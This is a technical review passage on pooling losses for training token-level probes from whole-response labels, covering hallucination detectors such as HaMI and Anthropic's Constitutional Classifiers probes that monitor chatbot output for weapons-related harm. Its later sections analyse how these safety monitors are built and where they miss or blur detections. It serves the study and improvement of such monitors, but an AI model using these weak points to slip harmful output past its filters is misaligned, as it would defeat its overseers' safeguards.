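In the earlier Curie example, the maximum puts a gradient of −0.27 on "1871" alone, while the mean puts about −0.10 on all eight tokens. In the 400-token biography with one wrong token, the derivative of the response score with respect to that token's logit is 1 under the maximum, if that token scores highest, and 1/400 under the mean. Fujikawa and Sato prove a similar result for their detector, which pools features rather than scores. If at most $s$ of a response's $T$ tokens activate any given feature, the squared length of the gradient is larger under the maximum than under the mean by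 a factor of order $(T/s)^2$. They note that this result alone doesn't show that a detector trained on many responses learns faster with the maximum.

Learning is probably also slower with the maximum loss because it uses so few hidden states. A set of 1,900 answers averaging 17.5 tokens contains about 33,000 hidden states. In each pass through the data, label copying trains the probe on all of them, while the maximum loss trains it on 1,900. Most of the tokens that the maximum loss skips in good responses have labels that are certain to be 0.

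In some other applications, the network below the pooling step makes up for this. *Comparing the Max and Noisy-Or Pooling Functions in Multiple Instance Learning* (2018) points out that a recurrent or convolutional network passes the gradient from one time step to its neighbours. A probe on frozen hidden states can't do that, so its update uses only one hidden state per response.

### Dependence on the starting weights

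At the start of training the scores are close to random, so the highest-scoring token is close to a random choice. McFee, Salamon and Bello (2018), in *Adaptive pooling operators for weakly labeled sound event detection*, give this as the reason max pooling is sensitive to initialization and generally unstable. But if a linear probe's starting weights are independent normal draws, the spread of a token's score is proportional to the norm of its hidden state, so tokens with unusually large norms are more likely to score highest, whatever they mean.

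Training on only the highest-scoring token can leave a probe stuck after a poor initialization. Suppose an incorrect response contains "Warsaw", with an initial logit of 1, and "1871", with an initial logit of −1. The only other response that mentions Warsaw is correct, and "Warsaw" is its highest-scoring token too. For simplicity, assume each word has a single logit that can change independently. The incorrect response pushes the logit for "Warsaw" up and the correct one pushes it down, so it settles at 0, where the total loss is 1.39. Raising "1871" to 3 and lowering "Warsaw" to −3 would reduce the loss to about 0.10, but training never reaches those values because "1871" isn't the highest-scoring token and so its gradient is zero.

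With three correct responses about Warsaw instead of one, the score for "Warsaw" balances at a logit of −1.1. Before reaching that point, it drops below the score for "1871", which becomes the top token of the Curie response and gets a gradient of −0.73. The probe therefore gets stuck on the wrong word only when too few correct responses contain that word. Shared weights can also correct the choice, since training on wrong years in other responses can raise the score for "1871". Both effects are weaker with a few hundred training responses than with many thousands.

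### Second errors and wrong labels

If the Curie response had also given the wrong city, the gradient would still reach only the highest-scoring token, "1871", and would shrink towards zero as that token's probability approached 1. The city's score would rise only if the city resembled errors that scored highest in other responses. *Motion-Aware Feature for Improved Video Anomaly Detection* (2019) lists this as a limitation of training on the top-scoring segment of a surveillance video, since one video can show several abnormal events.

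Wang, Li and Metze (2018), in *A Comparison of Five Multiple Instance Learning Pooling Functions*, measured the effect in sound detection. They trained a network on 50,030 ten-second recordings whose labels name the vehicle and warning sounds present but not when they occur, and tested it on 488 recordings with timed labels. Recall below is the share of one-second segments containing a sound that the network found, and precision is the share of its detections that were right.

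| Pooling | Recall, segments | Precision, segments | F1, whole recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 27.7% | 49.0% | 45.3% |
| Mean | 48.5% | 36.0% | 50.0% |

The maximum missed far more than the mean and raised fewer false alarms. These figures overstate how well the mean would work on text. By Wang and colleagues' counts, a sound that occurs in a test recording fills about seven of its ten seconds on average, so the witness rate is around 70%. At a witness rate of a few per cent, the mean would mostly raise the scores of ordinary tokens. The maximum's low recall seems more likely to carry over to text, at least for responses with several errors or one error that spans several tokens.

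An error in a response label also affects a single token. If the grader misses the wrong year and labels the Curie response good, the gradient on "1871" is +0.73, almost three times as large as the correct label would have given and opposite in sign. Once the token's probability reaches 0.95, the ratio is 19 to 1. Mislabelling does limited damage when the training data contains many similar factual errors. If the grader misses one in ten, the token's probability settles near 0.9. If a rare kind of error appears in only two responses and one is mislabelled, the probability settles at 0.5.

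When the grader makes the opposite mistake and marks a correct answer wrong, the loss stays high until some token gets a high score. Training therefore raises the score of whichever token already scores highest, and only good responses containing that token can lower it again.

*Certainty Pooling for Multiple Instance Learning* (2020) also notes that the maximum is sensitive to a single stray high score. This sensitivity remains after training and gets worse as answers get longer. If each ordinary token independently has a 0.1% chance of scoring above the threshold, the probe will falsely flag 0.8% of correct eight-token answers and 33% of correct 400-token answers.

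### Averaging the top k

A top-k loss replaces the highest score with the average of the $k$ highest:

$$S = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i \in \mathcal{I}_k} z_i,$$

where $\mathcal{I}_k$ is the set of the $k$ tokens with the highest logits. With $k = 1$ this is the maximum, and with $k$ equal to the number of tokens it is the mean. The table applies it to the Curie response, with cross-entropy on the pooled logit.

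| $k$ | Pooled logit | Probability | Tokens that get a gradient | Gradient on each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.73 | 1871 | −0.27 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.62 | 1871, full stop | −0.19 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.50 | 1871, full stop, Warsaw | −0.17 |
| 8 | −1.5 | 0.18 | all | −0.10 |

A larger $k$ helps in a good response because the loss lowers the scores of more tokens whose labels are certain, but in a bad response it helps only as long as there are at least $k$ offending tokens. The Curie response has fewer than three, so at $k = 3$ the loss also raises the score of the correct city.

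*Weakly-supervised Video Anomaly Detection with Robust Temporal Feature Magnitude Learning* (2021) states the same limit for video. Its method ranks snippets by the length of their feature vectors instead of a score, and compares the average length of the top $k$ in abnormal and normal videos. The gap is largest when $k$ is no greater than the number of abnormal snippets. The right $k$ thus depends on the witness count, which can't be read from response labels. Softened maxima, covered in the next section, avoid a hard cut-off by giving every token some weight.

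### HaMI's training rule

HaMI, the hallucination detector by Niu and colleagues, applies the top-k idea to the hidden states of a language model. For a response of $l$ tokens it sets

$$k = \lfloor 0.1\,l \rfloor + 1,$$

which is 1 for answers of up to nine tokens, 2 for 10 to 19 tokens and 41 for a 400-token answer. The Curie response has eight tokens, so there HaMI trains on the plain maximum.

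A small network with a sigmoid output gives each token a probability. Let $s^+$ be the average of the top $k$ probabilities in a hallucinated response and $s^-$ the same average in a correct one. The main loss is

$$L_{\text{MIL}} = 1 - s^+ + s^-.$$

Niu and colleagues write $s^+$ and $s^-$ inside norm signs, which have no effect because each is a single positive number. The loss is 0 when every selected token in the bad response has probability 1 and every selected token in the good one has probability 0. The paper calls the tokens selected from good responses hard negatives, meaning the correct tokens that look most like hallucinations.

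A very similar loss appeared in *Real-world Anomaly Detection in Surveillance Videos* (2018), which compares the highest-scoring segment of an abnormal video with the highest-scoring segment of a normal one. That version has a hinge, which sets the loss to zero once the gap between the two scores is wide enough. HaMI's loss can't fall below zero anyway, because its scores lie between 0 and 1.

This ranking loss differs from cross-entropy in how hard it pushes. For $k = 1$, its gradient on the top token's logit is $-p(1-p)$ in a bad response and $+p(1-p)$ in a good one:

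| Case | Cross-entropy | Ranking loss |
|---|---|---|
| Bad response, top probability 0.73 | −0.27 | −0.20 |
| Bad response, top probability 0.05 | −0.95 | −0.05 |
| Good response, top probability 0.95 | +0.95 | +0.05 |

When the probe is confidently wrong about a response, cross-entropy produces its largest gradient, while the ranking loss produces almost none. This makes HaMI less sensitive to grading mistakes, since one bad response mislabeled "good" can't do much to lower the score of a well-learned error token. But if every token in a bad response starts with a very low score, the scores may stay low. *Motion-Aware Feature for Improved Video Anomaly Detection* reports a related problem with the hinged version of the loss, which can easily end up predicting that most video segments are normal.

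The second part of HaMI's loss is a smoothness term, which penalises differences between neighbouring tokens:

$$L_{\text{smooth}} = (p_i - p_{i-1})^2.$$

Niu and colleagues add a term to the main loss, with no weighting factor, that penalises differences between the scores of adjacent tokens. They argue that these scores should be similar because a language model generates each token based on those before it. Unlike the maximum, this term gives a gradient to every token whose score differs from a neighbour's. However, it doesn't use the response label, so it can spread a high score to neighbouring tokens even when that score is wrong.

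On the Curie response, "1871" has a probability of 0.73, while the neighbouring "in" and full stop have 0.12 and 0.50. The step from "in" to "1871" accounts for 78% of the smoothness penalty over the whole response. The penalty pushes the year's probability down and that of the harmless "in" up. Niu and colleagues define the penalty for one pair of tokens without specifying whether they sum or average over pairs, and the choice matters here. The main loss has a gradient of −1 with respect to the year's probability. The penalty adds 1.69 if summed, which is enough to reverse the gradient's sign, and 0.24 if averaged. The penalty is better suited to errors that span several tokens than to an isolated wrong token, which is its worst case.

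The surveillance paper also had a smoothness term, plus a sparsity term that keeps most scores low because anomalies are usually brief. HaMI has no sparsity term, so ordinary tokens in bad responses get low scores only to the extent that similar tokens appear among the top $k$ in good responses.

### Scaling hidden states by uncertainty

HaMI's last component changes the input to the probe. Before scoring, it multiplies each hidden state by a factor that depends on a measure $P$ of how sure the language model is:

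$$\mathbf{h}' = (1 + \lambda P)\,\mathbf{h}, \qquad \lambda = 1.$$

Niu and colleagues tried three measures for $P$. The first is the probability the language model gave the token when generating it. The second is the perplexity of the whole response, computed from its average negative log-probability. For the third, HaMI's default, they sampled several answers to the same question and grouped them by meaning. $P$ is the share of samples in the same group as the answer being tested. If four of six samples agree, all the hidden states in those four answers are multiplied by 1.67.

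The third measure is a good indicator of correctness. For Llama-3.1-8B on the trivia dataset TriviaQA, Fujikawa and Sato found an average $P$ of 0.93 for correct answers and 0.45 for hallucinated ones. They also found that the scaling lowers HaMI's logits on average, and more so for correct answers, which widens the gap between the two classes. However, the measure is slow to compute. Niu and colleagues report that it takes about 7.6 seconds per question for Llama-3.1-8B and 46 seconds for a 70-billion-parameter model.

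This measure has one value for the whole response, so it contains no information about which token is wrong. With a linear probe, the scaled logit is $(1+\lambda P)\,\mathbf{w}^\top\mathbf{h}_i + b$, so scaling does not change the order of the tokens within a response. HaMI's probe is a two-layer network, so scaling can change the order, but any gain in response-level AUROC from this measure is a gain in judging responses. Of the three measures, only the token probability varies within a response, and it helped least. On TriviaQA with Llama-3.1-8B, AUROC was 0.854 without scaling, 0.856 with the token probability, 0.871 with perplexity and 0.897 with agreement between samples.

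### HaMI's results

Niu and colleagues tested HaMI on four question-answering datasets: TriviaQA, SQuAD, Natural Questions and the biomedical BioASQ. The models answered without a supporting passage, and an automatic grader labelled the answers. Most of the grader's mistakes were on answers it had marked wrong, so Niu and colleagues had it grade those again and dropped any whose two grades differed. This removes some correct answers labelled "hallucinated", but not hallucinations that the grader marked correct. About 1,900 responses per dataset remained for training and about 400 for testing. They used a separate validation set to choose which layer to take hidden states from.

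The table gives the response-level AUROC, with and without the scaling by agreement between samples.

| Model | Scaling | TriviaQA | SQuAD | Natural Questions | BioASQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | no | 0.854 | 0.783 | 0.788 | 0.823 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | yes | 0.897 | 0.826 | 0.820 | 0.836 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | no | 0.883 | 0.813 | 0.843 | 0.873 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | yes | 0.903 | 0.837 | 0.867 | 0.888 |
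| Llama-3.3-70B | no | 0.858 | 0.765 | 0.820 | 0.813 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | yes | 0.891 | 0.774 | 0.846 | 0.825 |

Scaling helped in all twelve cases, by 0.03 on average for the smallest model and 0.02 for the other two. The unscaled version is the fairer test of the training rule. It beat the next-best method, SAPLMA, in every case, by about 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04 on average for the three models in the order of the table. SAPLMA is a four-layer network that reads only the last token's hidden state. The 0.04 lead comes mostly from two datasets, SQuAD and BioASQ. Fujikawa and Sato later re-tested HaMI against other pooling rules, and their results belong in the discussion of pooling hidden states.

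HaMI also transferred fairly well. When Niu and colleagues trained it on one dataset and tested it on another, its average AUROC fell by at most 4.5% from the same-dataset result, and it beat SAPLMA by 7 to 9%. Increasing the probe from one layer to four changed AUROC only marginally.

Niu and colleagues compared HaMI with versions that always use the same token position, to isolate the effect of choosing tokens. The figures are again response-level AUROC.

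| Model and dataset | First token | Second to last | Last token | HaMI's top $k$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, TriviaQA | 0.849 | 0.878 | 0.890 | 0.897 |
| Llama, SQuAD | 0.774 | 0.778 | 0.804 | 0.826 |
| Mistral, TriviaQA | 0.844 | 0.849 | 0.873 | 0.903 |
| Mistral, SQuAD | 0.799 | 0.807 | 0.825 | 0.837 |

The HaMI column shows the scaled version. The paper doesn't state whether the fixed positions had the same scaling, but they probably did, since the last token scores 0.890, well above unscaled HaMI's 0.854. If so, choosing tokens adds between 0.007 and 0.030 over always taking the last one. If the fixed positions had no scaling, the last token alone would score higher than unscaled HaMI on both datasets with Llama.

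The smallest of these gains, 0.007, is hard to distinguish from chance. With 400 test responses, the standard error of an AUROC near 0.89 is roughly 0.02. The standard error of the difference is smaller if both methods score the same responses, but a gain of 0.007 is still weak evidence of an improvement.

Niu and colleagues argue that choosing tokens helps more as answers get longer. In the four rows, HaMI's lead over the last token is 0.007 at an average answer length of 10 tokens, 0.030 at 13.5, 0.012 at 15 and 0.022 at 17.5. The lead is smallest for the shortest answers, but it shows no trend across the other three rows.

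They also varied the fraction 0.1 in the formula for $k$ from 0 to 0.2 and found stable performance throughout. A fraction of 0 gives $k = 1$, so on these datasets averaging the top $k$ did about as well as the plain maximum. At the average lengths above, a fraction of 0.2 gives only three or four tokens, so the experiment covers a narrow range of $k$.

### Evidence about location

All of HaMI's reported evaluation scores are for whole responses. The evidence about individual tokens is a figure showing one hallucinated and one correct answer, with the two highest-scoring tokens marked. The highest score in the hallucinated answer is well above any score in the correct one, and Niu and colleagues find that the marked tokens match the part that answers the question. They also say that the selected tokens may lie anywhere near the exact answer, which they connect to the smoothness term. No experiment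 compares the token scores with span labels.

Such a comparison would be easy to pass on this data. The prompt asks for one complete sentence, and the answers are short enough that $k$ is usually 1 or 2. Fujikawa and Sato, using the same prompt, measured a median of five tokens for Llama-3.1-8B's answers on TriviaQA. A five-token answer typically contains one fact, so a probe that always scored the name or date highest would nearly always locate the error when there was one, without having to pick out the wrong fact from several.

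The rule averages more tokens in longer answers, so a single wrong token has less effect on the average. In the 400-token biography, suppose the wrong token has a probability of 0.99 and the next 40 tokens have 0.05 each. The top 41 then average 0.07, and the main loss for that response is 0.93 out of a maximum of 1. The wrong token's probability can barely rise, so the loss can fall much further only if the probabilities of the 40 correct tokens rise. A smaller fraction, or a fixed $k$, would reduce this problem.

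A probe trained on the maximum token score could also give its highest score to the full stop of every bad answer and lose little accuracy in judging responses. The last token's hidden state alone gives an AUROC of 0.890, so it already contains most of what the probe needs to judge the response.

In *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) saw something similar when they trained a model to score each step of a mathematical solution using only whether the final answer was right. Each instance is the solution up to a given step, so once a step is wrong, every later instance is positive. With max pooling, soon only the model's score at the last step was meaningful. They explain that the last instance contains the whole solution, which is enough to predict the label, so the loss does not make the earlier scores informative.

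They trained the language model itself, so it could learn to gather the evidence at the end. A probe on frozen hidden states can only use information already in those states. HaMI's figure shows high scores near the answer rather than at the end, but it covers only one example. Niu and colleagues do not report how often the top-scoring token falls inside the wrong answer or how often it is the last token, so their results do not show which is typical.

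## Softened maximum losses

The maximum trains one token of the Curie response, and the mean trains all eight equally. Several rules in between give every token some gradient and give high-scoring tokens more.

### Noisy-OR

Noisy-OR reads each token score as the probability that the token is at fault. It assumes the tokens are independent and computes the probability that at least one of them is at fault:

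$$P = 1 - \prod_i (1 - p_i).$$

For the Curie response the product is 0.06, so $P$ is 0.94. This is higher than the largest single-token probability, 0.73 for "1871", because the full stop (0.50) and "Warsaw" (0.27) also contribute.

With cross-entropy on $P$, the gradient on token $i$'s logit is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i} = \begin{cases} p_i & \text{if } Y = 0,\\[2pt] -\,p_i\,\dfrac{1-P}{P} & \text{if } Y = 1.\end{cases}$$

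The first line is the gradient a token would get if it were labelled 0. Noisy-OR therefore trains on every token in a good response, where all the labels are known to be 0, while the maximum ignores most of them. In a bad response, each token's gradient is proportional to its own probability and shrinks toward 0 as $P$ approaches 1. The factor $(1-P)/P$ is only 0.065 for the Curie response, so the gradient on "1871" is −0.05, compared with −0.27 under the maximum.

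With noisy-OR, $P$ grows with the length of the response, because every extra token multiplies the product by a number below 1. If each token has a probability of 0.02, an eight-token response gets 0.15 and a 400-token response gets 0.9997. If the long response is bad, its loss is almost zero and it barely trains the probe, even though no token scores above 0.02. If it is good, the loss is 8.1 and every score has to fall much further. *Comparing the Max and Noisy-Or Pooling Functions in Multiple Instance Learning* describes noisy-OR as lenient on misses and harsh on false alarms. In its speech recognition example, a speech sound scored about 0.02 throughout a recording of 130 time steps, and noisy-OR still gave a probability of 0.93 that the sound was present.

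Noisy-OR is harsh on false positives partly because it assumes that steps are independent. In one recording, a network trained with the maximum wrongly gave a sound a probability above 0.999 for seven steps in a row. The maximum gives a loss of 15.5 for this one mistake. Noisy-OR would have counted it seven times, for a loss of at least 48. It would likewise penalize a probe several times for wrongly flagging one name split into several tokens.

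The paper trained both rules on recordings labelled only with the speech sounds they contain. On the test set, the maximum got 40.7% of the sounds wrong and noisy-OR got 91.5% wrong. On vehicle and warning sounds, the two did about equally well at judging whole recordings, with F1 scores of 50.1% and 49.6%. For one-second segments, the F1 was 45.8% for the maximum and 40.9% for noisy-OR, even with the thresholds for both chosen on the test data. The paper concludes that noisy-OR suits only small bags. A paragraph of tokens is too large a bag, though a five-token answer might be small enough.

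### Log-sum-exp and softmax pooling

Log-sum-exp pools the logits instead of the probabilities. In the form that *Revisiting Multiple Instance Neural Networks* (2016) uses, with the temperature $\tau$ in place of its inverse,

$$S = \tau \log\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{z_i/\tau}\Big).$$

As $\tau$ falls to 0 this approaches the maximum, and as $\tau$ grows it approaches the mean.

Lowe, Trappenberg and Oore (2021), in *LogAvgExp Provides a Principled and Performant Global Pooling Operator*, show that log-sum-exp, the version without the division by $n$, is a natural "or" for logits. At $\tau = 1$, $e^{z_i}$ is the odds that token $i$ is at fault. If tokens are independent, the sum of these odds equals the probability that exactly one token is at fault divided by the probability that none is. This sum is 4.6 for the Curie response. Noisy-OR also counts the cases with two or more faults,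 which raises the odds to 15.4. The two rules agree closely when all scores are low. Log-sum-exp avoids multiplying many small numbers, which can underflow to zero, as *Weakly Supervised Medical Diagnosis and Localization from Multiple Resolutions* (2018) points out.

Softmax pooling takes a weighted average of the logits, with weights that grow exponentially with the logits themselves:

$$S = \sum_i w_i z_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{z_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}}.$$

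It has the same two limits but climbs towards the maximum faster. The table gives the pooled logit of the Curie response.

| Temperature | Log-sum-exp | Softmax pooling |
|---|---|---|
| very high (the mean) | −1.50 | −1.50 |
| 2 | −1.02 | −0.52 |
| 1 | −0.56 | 0.27 |
| 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.83 |
| near 0 (the maximum) | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The two rules also spread the gradient differently. For log-sum-exp, $\partial S/\partial z_i$ is simply $w_i$, which is always positive. For softmax pooling it is

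$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial z_i} = w_i\Big(1 + \frac{z_i - S}{\tau}\Big),$$

because raising a logit also changes the weights. The derivative is negative for any token whose logit lies more than $\tau$ below the pooled logit. The gradients of the loss on the Curie response, at temperature 1, are:

| Token | She, was | born, in, in | Warsaw | 1871 | full stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | −3 | −2 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
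| Noisy-OR | −0.003 | −0.008 | −0.017 | −0.047 | −0.032 |
| Log-sum-exp | −0.007 | −0.019 | −0.051 | −0.376 | −0.138 |
| Softmax pooling | +0.011 | +0.016 | +0.009 | −0.443 | −0.069 |

Softmax pooling raises the score of "1871" and lowers that of "Warsaw", as it should, but only because the probe already scores "1871" higher. If the scores were swapped, with "Warsaw" at 1 and "1871" at −1, softmax pooling would slightly lower the score of "1871", even though that incorrect year is what makes the response bad. Log-sum-exp would still raise it, with a gradient of −0.051. Softmax pooling therefore has a mild form of the self-confirmation that pseudo-labels have, which log-sum-exp avoids.

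Response length also affects these losses. If one token stands out, log-sum-exp gives roughly its logit minus $\tau \log n$. For a 400-token response at temperature 1 the deduction is about 6, so the wrong token needs a logit of about 6 before the response counts as bad. Under softmax pooling, the token has to score about 6 above the others to hold half of the weight. A lower temperature shrinks both gaps. *INSIGHT* (2025), which trains a robot controller's step-by-step calls for help from labels on whole episodes, uses log-sum-exp at the equivalent of $\tau = 1/6$, where the deduction for 400 steps is about 1. The paper cites stable gradients as one reason not to use a lower temperature. On the Curie response, however, this temperature puts 99.8% of the weight on "1871", so it differs little from the hard maximum.

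Applying the softmax to probabilities instead of logits brings the pooled value much closer to a plain average. Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so at temperature 1 no token can get more than $e$ (about 2.7) times the weight of another. The Curie response gets a pooled probability of 0.30, not far above its plain average of 0.24. McFee and colleagues compensate for this limited range by learning the inverse temperature during training.

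Wang and colleagues compared this rule with a "linear softmax", which weights each probability by itself:

$$P = \frac{\sum_i p_i^2}{\sum_i p_i}.$$

In a bad response, the linear softmax raises every score above $P/2$ and lowers every score below it. In the sound experiment described earlier, the softmax over probabilities found 48.6% of the segments that contained a sound, with a precision of 38.2%, almost the same as the mean. The linear softmax found 42.0% with a precision of 45.6%, and had the best segment F1 of the five rules tested, 43.7%. *Towards duration robust weakly supervised sound event detection* (2021) also found the linear version the most reliable. On one of its three datasets, softmax pooling over probabilities scored zero for finding where sounds start and stop, even when training could adjust the temperature. Errors are much rarer in text than sounds are in a clip, so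 the ranking may not carry over, but the rules close to the mean will probably fail on text too.

### From an all-token loss to a maximum

Temperature can stay fixed while the loss itself changes during training. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, did this for safety filters that Anthropic trained to stop a chatbot's harmful answers as they appear. Their filters are whole language models with a scoring layer on top, but the loss applies equally to a probe. The label $y$ covers the full text, and the filter has to give a verdict after every token, so the loss has one cross-entropy term per position. (They also add the ordinary next-word training loss to keep the model close to its original behaviour.)

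The probability in each term could be the token's own, $\sigma(z_t)$, which amounts to copying the label to every token. It could also be the highest probability so far, the cumulative maximum. That matches how the filter works in use, since it can't take back a decision to stop. Sharma and colleagues found that the cumulative maximum improved performance but could make training unstable, because only the maximum-scoring position gets a gradient. They therefore blend the two:

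$$p_t = (1-\omega)\,\sigma(z_t) + \omega \max_{s \le t} \sigma(z_s),$$

where $\omega$ starts at 0, rises in a straight line and reaches 1 three-quarters of the way through training.

The first phase can fix the stuck probe in the earlier example, where the maximum never trained "1871". Copying each response's label to all its tokens gives "Warsaw" one 1 and one 0, so its logit settles at 0, while "1871" gets only a 1, so its logit keeps rising. Once the loss uses the maximum, the maximum falls on "1871". The all-token phase only has to rank the tokens better than the random initialization does, even if its scores are poor.

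The cumulative maximum is still flawed for locating errors because it trains the prediction towards 1 at every position of a bad response, including those before the error. In the Curie response, "Warsaw" has the highest score so far at two positions, so it gets a gradient of −1.46 when the terms are summed, while "1871" gets −0.54.

### Weighting the loss by position

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, dealt with those early positions when they replaced part of Anthropic's filter with a linear probe. The probe reads the concatenated hidden states of all layers. Each training label covers a user's message and the model's reply together, but the probe has to classify the exchange continuously as the reply is being written.

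They first average the logits over a sliding window of the last $M$ tokens:

$$\bar z_t = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=0}^{M-1} z_{t-k}.$$

They then compute a cross-entropy at every position from the $M$-th onwards and weight these losses by a softmax over the averaged logits:

$$L = \sum_{t=M}^{T} w_t\,\mathrm{BCE}\big(y, \sigma(\bar z_t)\big), \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{t'=M}^{T} e^{\bar z_{t'}/\tau}}.$$

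The softmax here averages the losses at each position, so every position keeps its own prediction, whereas softmax pooling averages the scores and computes one loss. The settings were $\tau = 1$ and $M = 16$.

Without the window, the loss on the Curie response is 0.70, with 59% of the weight on "1871" and 22% on the full stop. Equal weights, which are the same as copying the response's label to every token, give 1.85, and the maximum alone gives 0.31. If the same eight scores came from a correct response, the loss would be 0.97 instead of the 0.35 that equal weights give, so the softened maximum penalizes a confident false alarm nearly three times as much.

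Cunningham and colleagues justify the weighting with two exchanges that begin with the same harmless text, only one of which turns harmful. An unweighted loss trains the probe to output 1 on the shared opening in the harmful exchange and 0 in the other, so its predicted probability there settles at 0.5. With the weights, a low score on the opening adds almost nothing to the loss in the harmful exchange, because later positions score much higher and get most of the weight. The probe can therefore score the text as harmless until the harm appears. Weighting by the logit's absolute value would lose this benefit, because a strongly negative logit would get as much weight as an equally strong positive one.

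The weights are relative, however, and many small ones add up. If a harmful exchange has 3,000 positions, with 50 harmful ones at a logit of 3 and the rest at −3, the harmless positions hold 13% of the weight and account for about 90% of the loss. Much of the training therefore still goes into raising scores that are correctly low. The problem fades once the gap between the two groups is wide. With logits of 5 and −5, the harmless positions hold 0.3% of the weight.

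At the start of training, when the logits are close together, the weights are nearly equal and the loss is close to the one obtained by copying the response's label to every token. As the logits spread out, the loss comes to depend mostly on the highest one. The weighting therefore has an effect similar to the annealing in the first Constitutional Classifiers, but needs no schedule.

### Ablations and results for the Constitutional Classifiers++ probe

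Cunningham and colleagues tested the choices on probes for Claude Sonnet 4. The test set was about 7,000 exchanges in which people tried to get information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They set each probe's threshold so that it refused 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of ordinary chatbot conversations. They then measured the share of test exchanges in which the model gave a harmful answer and the probe never flagged anything.

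The probe with both the window and the weighting, trained on all layers, let through about 1.4%. The probe with neither did worst of the four combinations, and adding either one recovered part of the difference. The weighted loss also beat the cumulative maximum and the annealed version when each was trained with the same window. A window of about 16 tokens worked best, and much shorter or longer windows gave worse results. Probes on fewer layers always did worse. Training on more than about a quarter of the data brought no gain, and soft labels from a larger classifier did about as well as the original yes-or-no labels.

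The finished probe missed fewer harmful answers than the smaller of two separate classifiers and nearly matched the larger, which Anthropic built from Claude Haiku 4.5, but it flagged harmless scientific questions more often. A probe on 46 layers with 4,096 entries each needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a small language model with 4 billion parameters needs roughly 8 billion. In a trial on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from December 2025 to January 2026, a probe of this kind sent about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the two together flagged 0.05%.

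All of these tests measure whether the probe raised an alarm somewhere in a harmful exchange, so an alarm ten sentences before the harmful passage would count as a success.

### What a window does to token scores

Cunningham and colleagues added the window so that one token with a very high score can't flag an exchange by itself. Suppose the wrong year in the 400-token biography is surrounded by tokens with logits of −3. Any 16-token window that contains it averages below zero unless the year's logit exceeds 45. This is useful if isolated high scores are false alarms, which is plausible for harmful content because it usually runs for several sentences. But a wrong date may produce a high score on only one token, and in that case the window can suppress a correct detection.

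Averaging over windows also blurs the edges of a span. With $M = 2$, the highest averaged logit in the Curie response drops from 1 to 0.5 and moves from "1871" to the full stop. In a longer example, if every token inside a harmful passage has a logit of 4 and every token outside it has a logit of −4, the average over a 16-token window first rises above zero at the ninth token of the passage and stays above zero for seven tokens after the passage ends.

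Averaging logits over a 16-token window blurs the probe itself as well as its output. Because the probe is linear, averaging 16 logits is the same as scoring the average of 16 hidden states, so the probe is trained only on these averages. One can still read the raw logits after training, but the loss does little to directly favour high values on the tokens responsible for the label rather than on their neighbours.

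Responses shorter than the window get a single prediction from the average of all their tokens, which is mean pooling. The Curie response would be one example. With a 16-token window, most of the training on the short question-answering sets that Niu and colleagues used to test HaMI would also be mean pooling.

### Requiring several windows to agree

A window of 16 tokens can still score high because of a technical term, and biologists and chemists use the same words in harmless conversations as malicious users do in harmful ones. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel et al., 2026) addresses this problem by keeping the 16-token window and replacing the softmax weighting with a top-$K$ loss on windows instead of tokens, with $K = 8$. *OwlSight* (2026), a monitor for the reasoning that models write before answering, uses a similar rule with $K = 2$ that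 averages probabilities, and only the two chosen windows receive a gradient.

He and colleagues add a penalty on harmless exchanges for window scores that vary a lot. Each window gets a soft weight $q_t = \sigma(\bar z_t/2)$, and the penalty is the weighted variance:

$$L_{\text{var}} = \frac{\sum_t q_t(\bar z_t - \mu)^2}{\sum_t q_t}, \qquad \mu = \frac{\sum_t q_t \bar z_t}{\sum_t q_t}.$$

The penalty is the variance of the window logits, multiplied by 0.01 and added to the main loss. For two windows with logits of −4 and 0, the population variance is 4, so the penalty adds 0.04. It does not apply to harmful exchanges, because harm can appear in separate places.

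He and colleagues argue that under the top-$K$ rule a harmful verdict needs support from at least eight windows. But one high-scoring token can raise all eight, because the 16-token windows move forward one token at a time and each token falls into 16 of them. If the surrounding scores are flat, the eight highest windows all contain that token and their average equals the single highest window, so the top-$K$ rule gives no more protection against one stray token than the window already does. The gains may come from something else, for example that the top-$K$ rule gives no gradient to the low-scoring windows of a harmful exchange, whereas the softmax weighting gives a little to each of thousands. He and colleagues don't test this explanation.

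The gains are large in one domain and small in the other. The table shows AUROC as a percentage, with the false-positive rate on a logarithmic scale from 0.1% to 10%, the range where a deployed filter has to work. Random scores would get about 2%.

| Training loss | Biology: Llama 3.1 | Qwen3 | Gemma 2 | Chemistry: Llama 3.1 | Qwen3 | Gemma 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax-weighted | 65.35 | 60.87 | 70.53 | 78.93 | 73.45 | 76.41 |
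| Softmax-weighted, with penalty | 68.99 | 63.20 | 72.81 | 79.30 | 74.37 | 77.29 |
| Top 8 windows | 78.83 | 77.72 | 82.87 | 80.96 | 75.52 | 77.60 |
| Top 8 windows, with penalty | 82.15 | 80.47 | 84.62 | 81.68 | 76.22 | 78.14 |

Cunningham and Wei also co-wrote this paper, which makes it less likely that the softmax-weighted baseline was badly set up. In chemistry the top-8 rule gains one to two points, less than its standard deviation of 2.8 across runs on Llama. In biology it gains 12 to 17 points. Ordinary AUROC on Llama rises only from 97.4% to 98.2% because most of the difference is at low false-positive rates.

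Most of the biology gain comes from one test set, an in-house collection of harmless and harmful biology conversations. On Gemma 2, the full method beats the softmax-weighted loss by about 27 points on this set and by one point on the other biology set. Plain softmax pooling, which has no window, scores 73.1 on the in-house set, and the full method scores 74.0. In chemistry, though, the window seems to help. On Qwen3, softmax pooling scores 63.6, the softmax-weighted loss with its window scores 73.5, and the full method scores 76.2.

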